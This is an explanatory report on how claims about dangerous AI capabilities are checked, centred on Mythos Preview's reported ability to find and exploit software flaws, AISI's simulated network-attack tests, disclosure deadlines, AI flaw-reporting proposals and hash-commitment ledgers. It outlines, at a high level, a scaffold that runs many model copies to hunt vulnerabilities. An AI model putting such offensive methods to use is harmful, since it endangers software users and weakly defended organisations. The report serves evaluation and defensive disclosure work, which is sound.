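# Checking claims about dangerous AI capabilities: disclosure, evaluation reports and replication

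## What does it mean to verify a claim that an AI system can cause serious harm?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Largely because of that ability, Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally. Almost everyone else had to judge the claim without access to the model.

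A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given thing under given conditions. Developers, government institutes and academics make such claims about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Companies and governments rely on these claims when deciding what to release or restrict. People who want to check them mostly borrow from older fields: the way computer security specialists report flaws, the rules scientists follow for describing their methods, and the practice of having someone else repeat an experiment.

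Verifying a claim, in the sense used here, falls well short of proving it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments, and they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They borrowed a three-part scheme from safety engineering, in which an argument links a claim to evidence. Many disputes about dangerous AI concern the argument. Both sides accept that a test took place and that the model got a certain score, but they disagree about what the result implies.

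Brundage and colleagues mostly had reassurances in mind, such as a promise that a cloud service is secure or that a company will not build systems intended to cause harm. They complained that developers phrased these too vaguely for anyone to assess. Anthropic's announcement was a warning, which raises a different problem because a company that calls its own product dangerous has a safety reason to hold back the evidence.

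### What a capability belongs to

A model, in the narrow sense, is the very large set of numbers that training produces and that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Developers save the model repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints under the same name can differ in ability and safeguards. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, most results come from the final checkpoint, but some describe earlier ones, and parts of the risk assessment draw on a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

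A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the one that Anthropic used to hunt for flaws:

- The model first ranked each file of the target program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs.
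- The researchers then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, inside a container cut off from the internet. The instruction amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability.
- Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and wrote a report.
- A final copy filtered out reports of flaws that were real but trivial.

So "Mythos found a bug" is shorthand for all of that, plus the money to run it.

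Elicitation is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, and much of it depends on how much computation they let the model use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still rising at that limit. Older models gain much less from extra tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, on a later round of AISI tests, describes GPT-4o levelling off early while the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. A test that allows few tokens can therefore make a strong model look much like a weak one.

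A capability belongs to the model, its scaffold and its budget together, so the model's name alone is a poor label for it. A complete capability claim has roughly the form "checkpoint M, in scaffold S, with budget B, succeeded at task T in k of n attempts". Press coverage tends to mention only M and T.

### Five kinds of claim

The narrowest claim is that a system did something once. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine answering over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. A single proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the flaw to anyone who runs it, can be enough to show that the flaw exists. To check whether the model found it unaided, a checker would also want the logs of the run. One success also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. The successful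 run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because they had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD for a little under $20,000 in total.

To verify a claim about how often an AI system succeeds, readers also need to know how often it failed. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. To judge such figures, readers need to know the number of attempts, the budget for each, what counted as success and whether the testers dropped any runs. The number of attempts matters because, if the ten attempts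 on the network were independent, three successes are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to about 65% (the usual exact 95% interval). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The true success rate may have doubled, but luck could fairly easily explain the difference on this network alone.

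Other claims are comparative, such as that one system does a task and others do not. Anthropic had its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make the target do what the attacker wants. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. AISI's comparison included a rival company's model, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Verifying a comparison requires results from every system named, and each must have had a fair try. Treating the systems identically doesn't guarantee this, because a scaffold tuned to one model may handicap another. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests in which people attack AI systems to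 find their weaknesses, applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. The claim that others do not do the task also implies that nobody could get any of them to do it with more effort.

That further claim is an absence claim, which says that a system cannot do a given thing or stays below a stated danger threshold. Anthropic made one about Mythos Preview on the same day as the hacking claims. It judged that the model did not reach its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". No single run can establish an absence, so the evidence has to be a record of serious but failed attempts at tests that a capable system would have passed. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's other simulated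 network, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part. In May, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The claims that matter most to the public are that an AI system has caused harm in the world or would cause it. Verifying past harm requires traces of the event and grounds for attributing it to the system. Verifying future harm requires more than a demonstrated capability. Anthropic worried that a broadly available Mythos Preview could speed up attacks. To assess that, one would also have to know who would get access, what those people could already do without it, which safeguards would hinder them and how well their targets defend themselves. AISI tested the model on networks with no active defenders and did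 not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

### From a test score to a claim

Psychologists have studied test validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score, for a century. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) applied this work to AI evaluation in *Measurement to Meaning*. They argue that a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, so the same test may be adequate for a modest claim but not for a broader one. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook), from a construct, which cannot (such as mathematical reasoning). The wider the gap between what was measured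 and what is claimed, the stronger the evidence has to be.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief drawn from that paper, applies the idea to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general needs more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in other subjects. The score gives little support to a claim about general reasoning ability, because the questions don't cover other kinds of reasoning and nobody has shown that GPQA scores predict performance on them.

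The brief poses five questions for any such step, and they transfer to hacking without much trouble:

- *Content*: does the test cover the relevant cases? The Last Ones is one network design.
- *Criterion*: do scores agree with some accepted standard? Success against real companies would be the obvious one, and AISI has said that it will track how AI-run penetration tests do on real systems.
- *Construct*: does the test measure the intended thing? Cooling Tower in April mostly measured the ability to get past office computers.
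- *External*: does the result hold in other settings, such as a network with people watching it?
- *Consequential*: what happens when people act on the result? Salaudeen and colleagues worry about false security over unsafe systems and also about needless restrictions on safe ones.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) turns part of this scheme into a grading rule. A claim is speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any one of the construct, content and external questions. If the evidence is reasonable on most of them, the claim is highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way the evidence points. The rule is strict, but sweeping claims about hacking ability probably deserve strictness. Under this rule, the claim that "Mythos Preview can take over a well-defended corporate network" would have been speculative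 in April 2026 because no test had included defenders, while AISI's narrower conclusion would have rated much higher.

### Who gains from overstating and understating

A developer may want high capability scores for a model's announcement and low ones for its risk assessment. A reputation for having the most powerful model attracts customers and investors. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this accusation against Anthropic, a competitor. But a developer can sell a model sooner, and with fewer obligations, if the model stays below a danger threshold.

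Altman had a competitor's interest in saying what he said, and so did Fort. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap, openly available models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model, and his firm, AISLE, builds such a system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models had received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. It also lists well-known commentators who had quoted the study against Anthropic.

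The stakes for regulators, campaigners and academics are less visible, and we have to infer them more from their positions than from documents. An alarming result helps a regulator or a testing institute argue for money and powers, while a reassuring one helps a government avoid a fight with an industry it wants to attract. Campaigners can get attention either by using frightening findings to argue for limits on AI or by debunking them as hype. Academics' incentives are better documented. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes how competition for grants, tenure and space in prestigious journals rewards scientists who overstate their results.

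A claim can be true even if the company making it benefits from it. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among Anthropic's partners, thought the risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. The same post quoted Anthropic's statement that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released one less than three months after the April announcement, with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. That timing fits both a marketing scare that ended when the product was ready and a safety plan that worked, so guessing at Anthropic's motives does little to show whether its claim was true.

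### Three practices for checking

In computer security, coordinated vulnerability disclosure means that whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. It is a compromise between protecting users and letting others see the evidence. Anthropic adopted it for the flaws that Mythos Preview found, over 99% of which had no patch in April. Outsiders could therefore examine very little at first, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

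The practice of detailed reporting comes from the sciences. In the 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout started what he called the reproducible research movement, which expected researchers to share their data and code because small mistakes in code could produce seriously wrong results. Medical researchers introduced public registration of trials and detailed protocols. System cards and evaluation reports are the nearest equivalents in AI, but they still fall short. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, found agreement that communication and reporting are weak.

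Independent replication comes from experimental science, where a result becomes more credible when other people reach it using their own data and instruments. The terminology is inconsistent. The National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, adopted nearly the opposite usage.

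For AI capabilities, the useful distinction between reproduction and replication differs slightly from the Academies', because running a model again usually produces new outputs even when nothing else has changed. Reproducing a result means running the same test again with the original checkpoint, scaffold, tasks and budget. This can reveal mistakes, lucky runs and selective counting. Replicating a result means testing the same claim independently, with new runs, tasks or methods, which can also reveal that the original test was badly chosen. If Anthropic shared the materials for its Firefox experiment and someone else got close to 181 exploits, that would be a reproduction. AISI's tests on simulated networks are closer to a replication of the broader claim that Mythos Preview is unusually good at autonomous hacking, but they don't check the Firefox count. Either kind of check requires access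 to the model, which only Anthropic could grant in April 2026.

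## How does security disclosure check a claim, and where does the comparison with AI fail?

A researcher who claims to have found a security flaw in a web browser need only convince the browser's maintainers at first. They have the code, know how to test the claim and badly want to know whether it is true. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure starts with this private check and makes a public one possible once a fix is out. This approach is attractive for claims about AI, where the evidence is often too dangerous to publish, but it was developed for software flaws, which are different from capabilities.

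The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and sets out what it has learned in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC adapts its list of phases from an international standard. With a few of them split up, a typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher discovers a flaw, say a malformed message that crashes a program.
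2. The researcher writes a proof of concept that triggers the crash.
3. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
4. The maintainer tries to reproduce the problem and decides how urgent it is.
5. The maintainer writes and tests a fix, usually a patch, which is a change to the program's code.
6. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE identifier (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
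7. The maintainer, the researcher or the coordinator publishes the details, and users install the patch.

Most of the verification happens when the maintainer runs the proof of concept. If the program crashes on the maintainer's own machine, the claim is hard to dispute. CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, a guide for people who receive reports, describes a report as "basically an assertion" and treats replication of its main claims as an important step. A report counts as credible once the vendor or a third-party analyst confirms the flaw. According to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), analysts at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, check that a reported flaw is new, ask the vendor to validate the researcher's claims and, if necessary, ask a laboratory to assess the technical impact.

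Once the patch is released, outsiders can also check the claim and no longer have to trust the finder or the maintainer. Anyone who can read the code can compare it before and after the patch to see what was wrong. Anyone with the proof of concept can run it on both versions, and it should work on the old one and fail on the new one.

A CVE identifier is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that an authorised body has recorded the flaw, not that anybody outside the company has reproduced it. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, vendors with the authority to issue identifiers preferably do so for their own products, and CERT/CC issues them when the vendors can't or won't.

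When nobody can confirm a report quickly, the analyst has to judge it on its face. CERT/CC recommends starting from a presumption of credibility, since a little extra work on a bad report does less harm than rejecting a real one. Precise versions, enough detail to reproduce the flaw and a sober account of its impact make a report more credible. A sales pitch or extraordinary claims without matching evidence make it less credible. A dire impact from a flaw that was trivial to find also counts against a report, because others have usually found the easy flaws in an established product already. CERT/CC makes an exception for a finder with a completely new method. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview would have done badly on a couple of these points, because it was a company's extraordinary claim about its own product, but there was a good case for applying the new-method exception.

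However, the maintainer confirms only that the flaw exists. CERT/CC tells analysts to separate whether a vulnerability exists from what the reporter says about its impact, and who or what found it hardly comes up. The OpenBSD developers could reproduce and patch the crash without learning anything about how Mythos Preview had found it. A long series of confirmed flaws is still decent evidence of a capability, because something must have found them, but it doesn't show the failed attempts, the budget or the human help.

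### Deadlines, and the quarrel behind them

Disclosure used to be much more contentious. In the 1990s, many researchers reported flaws privately, only for vendors to do nothing. According to a 2001 account on the mailing list Information Security News, many flaws stayed unfixed for years, and the "full disclosure" movement grew out of frustration with this. Its supporters published everything at once, often with working attack code, to embarrass vendors into fixing the flaws. Attackers also read the mailing lists where these details appeared, according to the same account.

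In October 2001, after a year of computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda, Microsoft's Scott Culp attacked the practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), accusing the security community of supplying "blueprints" for the worms. His main evidence, preserved in the University of Fribourg's archive of the dispute, was that every one of the worms had exploited a flaw for which step-by-step instructions had been widely published. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disagreed. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007), he argued that the case for secrecy wrongly assumes that attackers can't discover flaws on their own and that companies will spend money on fixing flaws nobody knows about.

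Both had a point, and the deadline was the compromise. Government Technology reported in 2000 that CERT/CC would start publishing flaws 45 days after the initial report, in most cases whether or not a patch existed, but would still withhold exploit code. Withholding the code protects users from attackers who won't write their own, but it makes verification harder because outsiders have to rebuild the demonstration themselves. Google (2015) added an argument for deadlines that it called uncomfortable: attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so advanced attackers often already know about a flaw that a researcher finds in an important target.

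The usual disclosure deadlines now run from about six weeks to four months. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, has a *90+30 policy*, and the security firm VulnCheck has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| Policy | Standard deadline | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter for active attacks or especially serious threats; longer if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
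| Google Project Zero | 90 days | If the vendor patches in time, details follow 30 days after the patch; 7 days instead of 90 for flaws already under attack |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | The firm's customers may receive details earlier so that they can defend themselves |

If a vendor patches a vulnerability within 90 days of Project Zero reporting it, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details then, unless the vendor can promise a patch within another two weeks.

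Deadlines also help with checking claims, because they limit how long a finder can ask to be believed without showing evidence. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial of a stricter rule. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes only the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. This is not enough to check the flaw, but anyone can note the deadline and see whether the details appear. Big Sleep, Google's AI-based project for finding flaws, joined the trial, so the rule already covers discoveries made with AI. A finder can go further and publish a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint that later proves the secret report has not changed.

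All of this assumes that maintainers can keep up with the reports. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it had found. A 90-day deadline designed for reports from a few human researchers may be too short for a volunteer who receives many in one week, but too long if attackers with similar models are finding the same flaws. CPO Magazine reports that government guidance on disclosure came out while organisations were preparing for flaws to be discovered at "machine speed" and considering major changes to how they fix and report them.

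### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI systems also have flaws, such as safeguards that fail or private data that leaks into answers. People who find these flaws often have no suitable place to report them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise a proposal they wrote with 32 co-authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. They write that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one developer when others are also affected.

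Their remedy begins with a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Software reports rarely need these statistics, but they are probably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone verifying a claim. Developers would set up a channel for these reports and pay bounties for them. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including model developers, hosting services and government agencies, and would set a date for telling the public.

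The proposal also includes a legal safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action against researchers who tested its system in good faith. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover most serious testing. In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* presents the idea as part of a longer campaign for similar protection for people who study online platforms. The bug-reporting company HackerOne, which would benefit from more such programmes, also supports the safe harbour. Without it, an outsider who tries to replicate a developer's claim risks a lawsuit, but it would not give outsiders a right of access to a model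 that the developer keeps to itself.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reporting AI flaws. They first compared 12 existing systems, run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only 3 of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, 9 provided for public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. They concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

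They found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. To act on a report, developers also need the exact version and whether the reporter used the model through the website, a programming interface or somebody else's product. Without these details, a developer who fails to reproduce the flaw can't tell whether the report was wrong or the system was different.

FLARE-AI asks as few as six questions and adds more only where they apply. It turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default, it keeps nothing on a central server, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal.

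Much of this is not yet in place. The coordination centre and the industry-wide safe harbour are still proposals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already run channels for outside reports, and CERT/CC and CISA accept reports about any system. FLARE-AI is open-source software with a public demo, and several of the organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted have committed to connecting with it. The team tested prototypes with researchers who had real flaws to report, but left for future work whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

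The law on disclosure is more developed for ordinary software than for AI. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a 2016 French law that protects people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, if they report only to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. It also lists the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to comply fully by December 2027.

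### Where a capability differs from a flaw

Suppose an outside researcher finds that a released model can do something dangerous that its developer missed, and wants to report it as they would a software flaw.

The discovery of a dangerous capability may not count as the discovery of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of some explicit or implicit policy, for example on safety or security. A model that leaks its users' data fits this definition, but a model that is very good at finding bugs may be doing what its developer sells it to do, and both defenders and attackers can use that ability. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, five accept reports of "hazards", meaning conditions that may lead to harm, which is the natural category for a dangerous capability, but none of those five belongs to a major AI developer.

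Even if the developer accepts the report, it cannot write a patch that removes the ability as a software patch removes a flaw. It can retrain the model, add safeguards or withdraw it, but the model may still have the ability. This removes the public part of the check. With software, the proof of concept fails after the patch because the flaw is gone. If a model refuses a request that it used to fulfil, outsiders learn only that it refuses that request. They have no changed code to inspect, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

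The developer's private check is also harder for AI, because results vary from run to run. Some software flaws are intermittent too, but a good proof of concept usually works every time. If an AI behaviour appears in 1% of runs, a developer who tries the reported prompt 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it, and needs 299 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure to reproduce the behaviour may therefore be very weak evidence against the claim, which is a good reason for the 2025 proposal to include frequency statistics. A multi-day hacking task is even harder to check, since each attempt may be expensive and depends on a scaffold that the developer may not have.

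Whoever discloses a flaw must also decide whom else to tell. CERT/CC faced this problem years ago, when it published a warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, whoever made them, are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, and gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. In its guide, CERT/CC asks whether it should have notified the researchers whose paper defined gradient descent, who could hardly have fixed the deployed products, or the developers of those products, whom nobody could list.

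Flaws in general-purpose models often transfer from one model to another, as Longpre and Appel point out, so publishing a flaw once the first developer has repaired it exposes the other developers whose models share it. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, so the difference is one of degree. A second developer that finds the same capability in its own model shows that the finding is general, but failing to find it there reveals nothing about the first model.

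The people at risk are also usually different. A browser flaw endangers the browser's users, who can install the patch or switch browsers if the vendor is slow. A model that is good at hacking endangers hospitals and small companies that may never have dealt with its developer and have no patch to install. CERT/CC partly addresses such cases by sometimes warning operators of critical infrastructure before publication if it believes they are at risk. But full disclosure worked because publicity embarrassed software vendors into fixing flaws, and I know of no equivalent pressure on AI developers, who may gain customers from publicity about a powerful capability.

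### When does publication help the defenders?

Disclosure may also teach people how to carry out the attack. Culp acknowledged this about software in 2001, but knowledge of a software attack becomes less useful as people install the patch. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether the same holds for AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019, revised January 2020). Published research can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery on their own.

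Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because a maintainer can usually write a patch and attackers may well know about the flaw already. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted the security community's view that openness helps defenders, without checking whether the conditions behind it hold in AI. Misuse of AI is often harder to patch. For example, a better method for mass-producing convincing lies would exploit how people read and trust text, which no software update can correct.

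Shevlane and Dafoe also set out a reply, which is that researchers should warn society so that it has time to prepare. The examples at the time were two text generators from 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and described how people might misuse it, but held back the full version at first. The makers of Grover, which wrote fake news articles, argued for releasing it because it was also very good at recognising them.

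Raising an alarm like the one over GPT-2 requires announcing only that a capability exists, so the method can stay private. The argument for Grover requires publishing the system itself, and it works only where the attacking tool is also a defence. Mythos Preview partly fits both cases, since a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for maintainers. I think Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports disclosing some parts of the work and withholding others. Publishing the details of each flaw favours defenders once a patch is out. The general method was to run many copies of a strong model on many files, which was simple enough for others to think of, so describing it probably gave away little. Anthropic withheld the model itself, which was the dangerous part.

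Anthropic's early access for selected partners is roughly the closest equivalent to a disclosure window for a capability. It lasted just under three months, about as long as Project Zero allows for fixing a single flaw. When an ordinary disclosure window ends, anyone can test whether the patch works, but nobody had a comparable test for whether the defenders were ready.

An alarm also has to be believable, and this conflicts with the need for secrecy. People expected to spend money on preparing will ask for evidence, and the most convincing evidence is often what an attacker would want.

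### Telling governments and competitors

One way around this is to show the evidence to a few recipients who can act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models report safety information to governments, to each other and to independent experts. The reports would cover test results, accidents, near misses, safeguards and dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, carrying out cyberattacks or helping to develop weapons.

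Governments would receive the most information, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and the independent experts would receive only the information on risks, harms and safeguards, which would keep commercial secrets from rivals. A reciprocity rule would exclude developers that contribute nothing. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions better is both a safeguard and a capability.

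The proposal fills some of the gaps in the software model. It includes capabilities that violate no policy, reaches other developers whose models may have the same capabilities, and lets governments act on behalf of people who are not the developer's customers. But the developer is now both the finder and the maintainer, so its report contains only its own claims about its own product. A government checks those claims afterwards by asking for more information or running further tests, possibly with independent auditors. It needs technical skill, secure systems, legal authority and enough independence to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and Kolt and colleagues expect these to take considerable time to build. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show that at least one government body could do part of this checking by 2026.

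Several leading companies promised the American government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. An order by President Biden went further and required developers to report the results of safety tests for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting, which Longpre and colleagues cite as a reason to standardise the forms. But an incident is harm that has already occurred, while the purpose of reporting a dangerous capability is to prevent the harm. Even a binding duty to report would leave most of the evidence confidential, so the public would depend on the judgement of the reviewers who had seen it.

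## Can a developer prove a finding that it cannot yet publish?

A developer can keep dangerous evidence secret and still ensure that any later change to it, even by the developer, would be noticed. Anthropic needed to do this in April 2026, when it held a large collection of software flaws found using Mythos Preview and maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments, which are strings of random-looking letters and digits that each stood for a secret report or a piece of attack code. They promised to replace each string with the document it stood for within 135 days of telling the affected maintainer. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger with many more hash commitments.

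### A commitment worked by hand

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string called its hash. The same document always produces the same hash, and with a good function nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on line 4125 of a program and wants to be able to prove this later without revealing the line now. The researcher uses a toy hash function that squares the line number and keeps the middle four digits.

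1. 4125² is 17,015,625, so the hash is 0156. The researcher publishes 0156 and nothing else.
2. The maintainer fixes the flaw, and the researcher announces that it was on line 4125.
3. Anyone can square 4125 and get 0156. If the researcher had tried to switch to line 4126, the square would have been 17,023,876 and the hash 0238, so the switch would have been obvious.

This toy function has two weaknesses. Line 8125 also produces 0156 (8125² is 66,015,625), so a dishonest researcher could wait to see which of the two lines turned out to be faulty. An attacker could also quickly run every line number through the function and inspect only the few that give 0156.

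Anthropic's ledger uses SHA-3-512, a public standard that produces 128-character hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-3-512 hash, so a developer can't prepare two versions and choose between them later. An attacker could still guess the contents of a short, predictable document. If it held only a project's name and a line number, the attacker could hash every plausible combination until one matched. The usual precaution is to add a random string to the document before hashing it. Anthropic doesn't list one among the document's fields, but nobody is likely to guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word.

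### What Anthropic seals, and when it opens it

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the committed document is a text file of labelled fields:

- the finding's identifier and title, the project and the type of bug
- the exact version of the code and the place in it where the flaw sits
- the times when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the record
- the severity in the judgement of Claude (Anthropic's family of models) and of an outside security firm
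- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a hash of the proof of concept

When Anthropic computes the hash, it writes "null" in any field that it can't or won't fill in. It also fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, since a single extra space would produce a completely different hash. The document contains only a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic could publish the document without releasing the working attack code, and it still couldn't replace that code with something better later.

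The public sees each finding in stages:

| Stage | Visible in the ledger |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the flaw | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug, with a link to the document |

On 2 November 2026 the newest entry in the ledger was dated 1 November, labelled "pre-disclosure" and had a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b. When Anthropic releases the document behind an entry like this, a reader can download it, compute its SHA-3-512 hash with a standard tool and compare the result with the ledger. The reader should use a copy of the ledger saved before the release, because a hash published together with its document doesn't show that the document existed earlier. After that, anyone with the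 right skills can follow the reproduction steps on the named version of the code.

### What a matching hash shows

If Anthropic published a document's hash in June and the document itself in September, it had that exact text by June. It can't have copied the finding from a patch released in August, or quietly corrected a wrong severity rating after June. Having a fixed rating helps test Claude's judgement. When an outside firm revises a rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the sealed one.

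A matching hash doesn't show that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files behind their hashes could be empty. An empty file always has the same hash, and none of their 15 hashes matches it, but a file of nonsense would be indistinguishable from a real report until somebody opened it. Someone has to reproduce a flaw to confirm that it is real, and even then its severity is a matter of judgement.

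The committed document also has no listed field for the model that found the flaw, the prompt, the number of attempts or any human help. It does have a field for the discovery time, but Anthropic fills that in itself. The commitment prevents Anthropic from changing the date later but doesn't prove that the date was true when entered.

A dishonest developer could also commit to many guesses and open only the correct ones. The researcher in the toy example could publish a hash for every line of the program and later reveal whichever line was faulty. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger and by marking the entries it withdraws, so readers can count the failures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 in the ledger on 2 November. But if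 Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers never learn what it contained.

The date of a commitment can be hard to check. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day when it computed the hash or first listed it. According to an early description of the ledger, preserved in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic would publish each hash immediately after an outside firm had validated the finding. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026) found that Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until late summer. A hash that Anthropic computed in June would therefore have had no public record for weeks.

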